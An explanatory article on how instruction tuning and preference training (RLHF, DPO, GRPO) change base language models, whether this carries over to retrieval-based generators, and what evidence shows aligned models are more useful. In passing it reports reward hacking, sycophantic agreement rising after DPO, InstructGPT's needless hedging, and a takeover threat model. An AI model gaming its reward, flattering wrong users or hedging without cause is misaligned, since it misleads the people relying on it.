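# Instruction alignment of base language models and its combination with retrieval-based generation

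## What are base models and retrieval-based generators, and why was the question asked?

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict what comes next in a text. The chat assistants most people know start out as base models. Their developers then train them further on instructions paired with good replies (instruction tuning), and usually also on judgements of which of two replies is better (preference tuning). Together, these two steps make up instruction alignment, which many researchers credit with making language models generally useful.

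Retrieval-based generators, which come from a different line of research, consult a searchable collection of text, called the datastore, while they write. Some also copy words or phrases from it into their output. *Retrieval Is Accurate Generation* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that does this and lists alignment among the work still to be done on it. This raises the questions of whether a language model needs instruction alignment to be useful, and whether that training still works in a model that reads or copies retrieved text.

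### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding picks the chunks by how often they occur. Until recently, chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because the model received the word as a few chunks rather than ten letters. The full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and everything a standard model writes is a sequence of tokens from it.

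Writing proceeds one token at a time. The model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model starts again with the text now one token longer. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To get each probability, the network passes the text so far through many layers of computation, which turn every token into a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on its surroundings. The vector for "bank" ends up different after "river" than after "money". The vector that the last layer produces at the final token serves as a summary of everything written so far, and researchers call it the hidden state. The model compares it with one stored vector per vocabulary entry by taking the dot product, that is, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding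 up the results. With h for the hidden state and e(x) for the stored vector of token x, the probability of x is

p(x | text so far) = exp(h · e(x)) / Σ exp(h · e(x′)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Cao and colleagues point out that choosing the next token is already a kind of search, with the hidden state as the query and the vocabulary as the collection. The search is lopsided because a deep network computes the query, but each candidate gets one fixed vector from a table. The formula doesn't require candidates to be single tokens, and their model adds phrases from real documents to the candidates.

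### What a base model does with an instruction

In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, an aligned version of its base model GPT-3, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The announcement showed how both models responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began with "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

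The base model's output is a reasonable guess given its training, even though it looks like a failure to understand. A line like that on a web page may well belong to a list of similar lines. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was trying to guess a pattern as though the prompt were "text on a random webpage" (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model can therefore get very good at prediction without getting much better at following instructions.

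### Two senses of "alignment"

Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and compare replies. They described the trained model as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". Cao and colleagues use "alignment" just as narrowly, to mean fine-tuning a language model to follow human instructions.

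Elsewhere, "alignment" covers far more. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, says it is commonly understood as the problem of making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. He draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible targets, which includes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals called alignment. The first is that a system reliably does what its users or developers want, and they place work like InstructGPT here under the label "Alignment as Fine-Tuning". The second is that deployed systems do not create or worsen undesirable social trends. The third concerns the danger that advanced future systems will pursue their own goals against human interests, up to taking control.

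These ideals can conflict. A model that makes up fewer facts is better aligned by the standard of doing what users want, but Jha and colleagues observe that people worried about takeover may object to the same improvement because it makes the system more capable. Obedience can also be harmful. Leike told Kahn, for the *Fortune* newsletter *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), that InstructGPT followed instructions so well that someone could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist. Textbooks sometimes mix the senses of alignment. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it by human values and goals, then presents instruction tuning as a common technique for achieving it. The question about retrieval-based generators concerns only the narrow sense, so even if instruction-following carries over to a model that copies text, we can't conclude anything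 about that model's goals.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in a datastore

During training, a language model stores a good deal of factual knowledge in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Researchers call this knowledge parametric. Non-parametric knowledge is kept outside the weights, in text or vectors that the system looks up as it runs. Despite the name, non-parametric systems still have many parameters. *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models* (2021) explains that they differ from parametric models because their size depends on the data they hold as well as on the network's design.

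Retrieval is attractive in practice because people can change the datastore without retraining anything. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. With the 2016 copy it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from the datastore. Information is also easier to delete from a datastore than from weights. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms, Han,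 Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores as the strongest option for tracing where information came from and for removing it, and weights as the weakest.

### Where retrieved text enters

Retrieval can act on what goes into the model or on what comes out of it.

At the input level, the system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. For example, a model asked who the president of Peru is also receives a Wikipedia passage about Peru's government. Lewis and colleagues joined the passage to the question. RETRO, another system, instead feeds retrieved chunks of text into the middle of the network through extra attention layers, which let a model weigh one piece of text while processing another. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, treat these as separate designs, "input augmentation" and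 "intermediate fusion". They are grouped here because in both the model still composes its answer from its own vocabulary.

At the output level, the retrieved text changes the probabilities of the next token or phrase directly: after "The president of Peru is", the system looks up similar contexts in its datastore and raises the probability of the names that followed them. The standard example is the k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. Its builders run a trained model over a body of text and, at every position, store the hidden state together with the token that came next. When the model later writes, the system finds the stored states closest to the current one, gives more weight to the closer ones, and turns the tokens attached to them into a second probability distribution. *MLP Memory* (2025) gives the mixture as

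p(next token) = λ · p_kNN(next token) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(next token)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the datastore counts. Suppose λ is 0.25, the model alone gives a name a probability of 0.2, and the retrieved neighbours give it 0.8. The mixture gives it 0.35. Phrase-retrieving generators such as the one by Cao and colleagues also work at the output level, but they choose among whole phrases and tokens in one common ranking.

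*SILO Language Models* (2023) contrasts retrieval at the two levels. Passages in the prompt affect the output only through the model, while a kNN datastore changes the output distribution directly and so relies less on the model's weights. That may be an advantage for factual knowledge. But instruction alignment works by changing the weights, so reducing their influence on the next token could also weaken the effect of that training.

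Retrieval at the output level also takes much more storage. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) reports that a kNN datastore needs (2d + 4) bytes for every position in the text, where d is the length of the hidden state, or about 2,000 bytes for a hidden state of 1,000 numbers. A keyword index and the passages together took under 4 bytes per position. In that paper's comparison, the kNN datastore took 570 GiB and its search index another 5 GiB, while the text and index for input-level retrieval took about 5 GiB in total. Keeping knowledge outside the weights also doesn't guarantee that people can read it. *Co-LMLM* (2026) objects that the memory of both kNN-LM and RETRO is not directly inspectable or editable. This objection seems fairer to kNN-LM, whose entries are vectors with a token attached, than to RETRO, which retrieves chunks of text.

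### Perplexity and MAUVE

Research on retrieval-based generators leans on two automatic scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gave every token of a text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20 on that text, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity on a test set doesn't measure the quality of the model's own writing, and a model that predicts human text well can still generate repetitive text.

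Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed *MAUVE* to compare human and model writing. The method converts texts from each collection into vectors with a separate language model, groups the vectors into clusters, and counts what share of each collection falls in each cluster. The model may write text that people hardly ever would, such as endless repetition, or it may fail to produce kinds of text that people write. MAUVE measures both errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because that divergence becomes infinite when one distribution assigns zero probability to something the other contains, the method compares each collection with blends of the two. Varying the blend traces a curve of one error against the other, and the area under the curve is the score. It lies between 0 and 1, higher is better, and it reaches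 1 only when the distributions are identical. Cao and colleagues report it as a percentage.

Neither score measures whether a text does what somebody asked for. GPT-3's list of further things to explain to a six-year-old could do well on both, since people put such lists on web pages. Appendix E of *Retrieval Is Accurate Generation* describes MAUVE as measuring how well the distributions of generated and human text match. This is more accurate than the paper's main text, which says MAUVE captures the "overall usefulness" of generated text. A high MAUVE score is therefore not evidence that a model does what people ask.

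### The remark in Appendix H

Cao and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and name two directions for future work in Appendix H. One is scaling the method beyond Wikipedia. The other is alignment, which they say "is important to make language models universally useful", attributing this finding to recent studies they do not name. Their tests used multiple-choice questions and document continuation, so they did not measure how well their model follows instructions.

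Calling alignment "important" is a weaker claim than calling it a "precondition". If some base model is useful for some work, alignment can still be important, provided it makes models useful for more tasks or to more people, but the claim that it is a precondition would be false. OpenAI already acknowledged in its announcement of InstructGPT that users could get GPT-3 to perform language tasks with carefully engineered prompts. Much therefore depends on the word "universally". It is far easier to believe that a model needs alignment to serve anyone who simply states what they want than that it needs alignment to be useful at all.

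Whether alignment carries over to retrieval is three questions, because retrieved text can affect generation at different points. In one case, a developer gives an aligned model passages to read. The tuned weights still choose every token, but it is unclear whether the model will follow the instruction and use the passages well when its input is full of text not written for the task.

A developer can also attach a copying component, such as a kNN datastore, to a model that is already aligned. The stored text then affects every next-token probability. If that text comes from encyclopedias and web pages, it makes the model more likely to continue the prompt as those documents would, although alignment was meant to make it reply instead. An aligned model's success at using retrieved passages in its prompt would be weak evidence that this setup works.

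Appendix H describes a different task as future work, which is to train a phrase-retrieving generator to follow instructions. The first difficulty is that the same reply can be split into tokens and retrieved phrases in many ways, and ordinary training data, made up of instructions and replies, doesn't show which of these generation paths the model should learn. A phrase table built from Wikipedia may also lack much of the wording that a helpful reply needs, in which case the model would have to fall back on single tokens.

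## How does instruction alignment change a base model?

Instruction alignment changes a base model's weights but usually not its architecture, and the aligned model still writes one token at a time. The training makes the model likely to follow a request with a reply rather than a list of similar requests. Developers first train the model to imitate good replies, then use later stages to raise the probability of replies that people or programs rate highly.

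### Instruction tuning

A base model receives one unbroken stream of text. To show where the user's words end and the reply begins, developers use a chat template, a fixed format with markers around each turn. In the template of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a pair of large Chinese models, one special token opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. The conversation is still a single sequence of tokens, and the model continues it from the assistant's marker.

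Small faults in a template can look like faults in the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's account of building six open models, describes a template that left out part of the definition of an airline-booking tool. The model then sometimes wrote "date_of_birth" where the tool required "dob". In one evaluation, fixing the template raised tool-use accuracy from 74.65% to 76.98%.

For training, the developers put an instruction x and a good reply y into the template and adjust the weights to make the reply more probable. Writing π for the probabilities the model gives, the loss on one example is

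loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with the sum running over the tokens of the reply.

If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole reply has a probability of 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. If training raises the token probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.0. Developers often divide the total loss over a dataset by the number of reply tokens. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends this to guard against bias from length.

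Base models are trained with a loss that counts every token. Instruction tuning uses the same loss but normally leaves out the instruction tokens, because the user will supply the instruction and the model only has to write the reply. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes an agent that searches the web, uses a mask that multiplies each token's loss term by 1 for the assistant's own words and by 0 for instructions and any text returned by a tool. Search results therefore affect what the model learns to write next, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

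Instruction tuning usually counts the loss only on replies, which is sometimes a poor choice. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) compared this with counting the loss on instructions too, across seven datasets. Counting both helped most when instructions were long and replies short, or when there were few training examples. On several datasets, models trained on both fitted the training replies less closely but predicted new replies better, which suggests that the usual method had overfitted.

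The loss also rewards the model for copying any flaws in the example replies. Other language models now write many of these replies. In one snapshot of the synthetic data for *K2-Horizon*, 9.2% of examples referred to a "desired oververbosity" level that nobody had set. The developers rejected such examples because they would have taught the new model to react to instructions its user never gave.

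### Learning from comparisons

Instruction tuning needs people to write good replies, but it is often easier to pick the better of two replies, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They also explain why imitating human text isn't enough. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should be able to recognize it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

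The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The instruction-tuned model writes two replies to the same instruction, and a person marks one as better. From many such pairs the developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), as the score of reply y. The Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

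p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With y⁺ for the reply the person preferred and y⁻ for the other, the reward model's loss is

loss = − log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the preferred reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses the preferred reply is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Both values depend only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

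The developers then train the language model to write replies that score well, but with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over instructions and the model's replies to them. π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in MAUVE, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the developers subtract β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] from the reward of each reply. If a reply is ten times as probable under the tuned model as under the starting model, and β is 0.1, the reward drops by 0.23.

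This penalty is needed because the reward model learned from the starting model's replies, so its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different from them. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce strange replies that score well but nobody would want. Zeng and Huang (2026) describe this as reward hacking in *StatLLaMA*. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

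The model picks discrete tokens, so developers can't pass a gradient from the reward directly back through the text. They use a reinforcement learning algorithm instead, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO requires generating new replies throughout training while keeping several networks running, which takes a lot of compute and often makes training unstable.

### Direct preference optimisation

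Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a known result about the objective above. For any reward r, the model that maximises reward minus penalty is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

So the ideal model takes the starting model's probabilities and scales up the replies with high rewards. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

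r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same instruction, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

loss = − log σ( β · log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

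For an example with invented numbers, take the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One reply uses simple words, and a person prefers it to a second one full of technical terms. Partway through training, the log-probabilities of the two replies are these:

| Reply | Starting model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple words (preferred) | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Technical terms (rejected) | −34 | −35 | −1 |

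The gap between the two changes is 2 − (−1) = 3. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.3). σ(0.3) is 0.574, so the loss is 0.554. At the start of training, the tuned and starting models were identical, so both changes were 0 and the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.693. The loss has fallen, but the technical reply is still about 150 times as probable as the preferred one. The DPO loss depends on how much each reply's probability has changed since the start of training, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee that the model will write the preferred reply.

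Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by how badly the model still ranks the pair. In the example, this weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43 and would keep shrinking as the gap between the two replies grew. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs less compute than PPO partly because it generates no new replies during training. The model therefore gets no feedback on mistakes it starts making during training, and the choice of pairs matters a great deal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a side effect in Olmo 3, a family of models with published training data. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement,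 or agreeing with a user who is wrong, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The rate was lower when DPO used only pairs judged by a GPT model than when it used only pairs built with a simpler heuristic.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

For some requests, a program can check whether the reply is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program in place of the learned reward model. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes its objective in the same form as RLHF's, with a reward of 1 if the reply passes the check and 0 if it fails, minus the drift penalty. In mathematics, the check may compare the final answer with a known one. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) does this and also lowers the reward for overlong replies.

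Training with automatic checks isn't strictly preference tuning, since nobody compares two replies. But developers run it in the same pipelines, and some of the checks test whether the model followed an instruction. The training data in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) mixes mathematics problems with prompts whose constraints a program can verify, such as a required number of words.

A common algorithm here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. For example, if correct replies earn 1, wrong replies earn 0, and two of eight replies are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct replies then get +0.75 and the others −0.25 (many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards). The update makes the correct replies more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight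 are right, or all eight wrong, every reply gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. PPO needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average instead.

Many requests have no answer that a simple program can check. For these, *DeepSeek-V4* drops the usual reward model, which gives a single score, and has the language model itself grade replies against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. The paper reports that this method needs only a small set of human annotations. However, the model's own judgement then plays a large part in what it learns, so any bias in that judgement is harder to catch.

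### How recent pipelines order the stages

InstructGPT went through instruction tuning, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) used instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and found that reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than directly after instruction tuning. The later stages can use a much lower learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. *WildTrace* (2026) trained its own Olmo 3 models with a learning rate 80 times lower for DPO and GRPO than for instruction tuning.

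Other developers repeat stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the training of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025. Its developers began with a small round of supervised training on worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. They then collected the model's best outputs for a second supervised round and finished with more reinforcement learning.

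In 2026 some developers split alignment training among specialist models. For *DeepSeek-V4*, they trained separate models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised training and then GRPO. They then used more than ten of these models as teachers for a single final model, through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own text, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher.

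The largest *K2-Horizon* model seems to reverse the usual training order. Its developers first used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, one of them for following instructions and declining to answer when appropriate. They merged the five sets of weights, which took minutes, and then ran supervised training to fill the remaining gaps. Two of the smaller models also had a short final stage of preference training to stop them from getting stuck in repetitive loops.

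However, the model had already been trained on instructions well before this, because its developers had included instruction-following data and conversations in the chat template in the later part of next-token training. Imitation therefore still came first, but as part of next-token training. This makes "base model" an ambiguous term for recent systems, since a model trained only on next-token prediction may still have been trained on many examples of people giving instructions and getting replies.

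### How the stages narrow the range of replies

A base model spreads probability over everything that might plausibly come next, and alignment concentrates it on fewer kinds of reply. Researchers can measure this by sampling many replies to the same prompt. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took 16 replies to each prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, across 15 tasks. They turned the replies into vectors and measured how far apart their meanings were. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

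| Training line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned from the outputs of two other models, and the Instruct models from a broader mix. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where diversity disappears depends on the data as well as the training method. The comparison is slightly imperfect because instruction tuning for the Instruct models started from the instruction-tuned Think model, so some of the diversity in the Instruct row had been lost and then regained.

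Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, where losing it does no harm. But on a test of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the drop remained when the researchers counted only correct replies. Models aligned only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety, partly because the training had left much of their behaviour unchanged. In creative writing, they stayed as varied as the base model but won only about half of their comparisons against it. The fully aligned models wrote more formulaic stories but won over 97% of theirs.

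### What developers now aim for

The methods above can train a model towards many kinds of behaviour, and developers have become more explicit about which kind they want. OpenAI publishes its aims in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models should understand people's intentions and values, as well as interpreting specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five guiding values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

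According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the model within both. A new part of the Model Spec covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet these aims, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters.

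### One reply, one sequence of tokens

All of these training methods treat a reply as a single sequence of tokens and need the probability of that sequence or its parts. This is easy to compute for a standard model. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts each reply in one fixed way. One pass through the network gives the probability of every token, and their product is the exact probability of the sequence. Instruction tuning uses the negative logarithm of this probability. DPO needs the probabilities of two replies, each under two models. The version of GRPO in *Marco DeepResearch* uses the ratio between a reply's probability under the current weights and its probability under slightly older ones.

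Even a standard model could write "landing" in more than one way, for instance as "land" followed by "ing". The full probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it into tokens. Developers ignore the alternatives to the tokenizer's own split, which is usually harmless because the model was trained mostly on that split and gives the others little probability.

Neither giving the model passages to read nor adding a kNN datastore changes any of this, because the output still consists of tokens from the model's own vocabulary. A phrase-retrieving generator, however, can produce the same text in more than one way. It can write "People went to the moon" one token at a time, or write "People" and then copy "went to the moon" from a document. Both paths may have substantial probability, and the probability of the text is their sum.

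Suppose these are the only two paths. Before tuning, the token path has a probability of 0.03 and the phrase path 0.01. After tuning, the two probabilities are swapped, so the text's total probability is still 0.04. But a developer who put only the token path into the DPO formula would get a change of log(0.01 / 0.03), or −1.1, and training would proceed as if the model had become less likely to give this reply.

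The probability of a single path is also harder to calculate, because the model's candidates at each step include every phrase in the table as well as the vocabulary. On-policy distillation as in *DeepSeek-V4* imposes a stricter condition. The student and teacher need the same list of candidates, because the method compares their probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every step.

Part of the problem is that ordinary training data lacks generation paths. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids this because the model writes the replies itself, so the system can record the path it took.

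## What shows that aligned models are more broadly useful?

Researchers have measured usefulness in different ways. Early studies measured scores on types of task the model had not been trained on, or how often people preferred its replies. Recent studies run a set of tests on the same model before and after each stage of training. The results are good evidence that aligned models do better when a person simply states what they want. They are much weaker evidence that alignment adds knowledge, and base models remain better at some tasks.

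### Unfamiliar types of task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN by instruction-tuning a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They grouped 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its examples into instructions, for instance "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?"

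The researchers then tested each type of task on a model trained only on other types. For inference questions, they also excluded paraphrase datasets from training because the two tasks are so similar. This is stricter than holding out single datasets, since a model trained on one set of inference questions has an advantage on another. Usefulness here meant doing an unfamiliar type of task from a description, with no worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call zero-shot performance.

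FLAN's gains over its base model were large. On one set of trivia questions, the base model answered 18.4% correctly and FLAN answered 55.0%. For French-to-English translation, the score rose from 7.2 to 35.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples.

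Two further experiments suggest that the instructions themselves mattered. Performance on the held-out tasks rose as Wei and colleagues added task clusters to the training data, and it had not levelled off at seven clusters, although the sentiment cluster added little. When they trained the model on the same tasks but removed the instructions, or replaced them with the name of the dataset, it did substantially worse on new tasks.

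However, the base model could already do much of what these scores suggest it couldn't. With ten example questions and answers in its prompt, it got 55.1% on the trivia questions, the same as FLAN without any examples. With five examples, its translation score rose to 34.7. In one test of turning structured data into sentences, the base model with three examples clearly beat FLAN without examples. Much of the benefit of tuning on these tasks was that users didn't have to find and format examples.

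Instruction tuning also did little for tasks that already looked like ordinary text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense and pronoun resolution, most of which involve completing a sentence or paragraph. On HellaSwag, where the task is to find the most plausible continuation of a passage, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning doesn't help when the task is the same as the base model's training task, because the instruction is then redundant.

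FLAN's other gains still show that it is more useful, even if they come from the format, because people usually phrase what they want as a request. A model that needs the request rewritten as an unfinished document is less useful to them, even with the same knowledge.

The effect of model size was less expected. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning helped the two largest, at 68 and 137 billion, but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

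This doesn't seem to be a general limit. Wei and colleagues cite an 11-billion-parameter model that a similar method improved. In 2022 Chung and colleagues extended the approach in Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5, varying the number of tasks and the size of the model. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, they raised the number of tasks to 1,836, added examples with step-by-step reasoning, and produced Flan-T5 in five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. FLAN's tuning had harmed models across most of that size range.

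### Replies that people prefer

Academic datasets contain many classification tasks because these are easy to score. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT on requests sent by OpenAI's customers, excluding customers whose data they had used in training. They measured usefulness by whether paid raters preferred its replies.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples to make it follow instructions. Raters even preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

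Customers had written the requests in this comparison for earlier InstructGPT models, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues also used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got much the same results. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which suggests that the preference did not come merely from raters rewarding habits they had taught the model. These raters were still a small group hired by the same company, and Ouyang and colleagues say more work is needed on how the models serve broader groups of users.

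A more serious problem is that raters can prefer a reply for its manner as well as its substance. InstructGPT tended to hedge. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned that preference.

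Raters also recorded specific faults that would matter to a user whatever the tone of the reply, so style doesn't explain the whole preference. InstructGPT more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and less often missed the point of the instruction entirely. In tasks such as summarising, where the reply should use only information from the input, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

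The same study gives some idea of how general FLAN-style models are. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on T0, a similar public collection. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. On a seven-point quality scale, the FLAN and T0 models scored about the same as GPT-3 with a good prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same service those customers used. Even so, a model that handles a dozen kinds of academic task from instructions alone can be mediocre at what most people ask of it.

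### The same model before and after each stage

A few developers now release a model's weights after every stage of training, which makes it easier to compare the model with its earlier versions. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three such families, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus. Karouzos and colleagues measured how alignment narrows the range of replies from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and also scored the quality of those replies. The table compares the base model with the finished Think (reasoning) and Instruct (direct-answer) versions.

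| Test | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), single answer correct | 56% | 93% | 80% |
| GSM8K, at least one of 16 answers correct | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| News summaries preferred to a reference summary | 26–48% | 83–95% | 83–95% |
| Complex user requests (WildBench score) | −2.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |

Almost all of Think's gain in mathematics came from the first stage, instruction tuning, which alone brought it to 92% on GSM8K. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning together added about one point. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored between 50% and 61%. They also satisfied only 49% of the constraints in IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, compared with 79% for Think.

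Some of this improvement comes from learning to reason at length, not just from learning to follow instructions. The same training stage taught Think both, because the replies it imitated were about 2.3 million worked solutions from two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning first, its WildBench score fell from 4.6 to 1.4.

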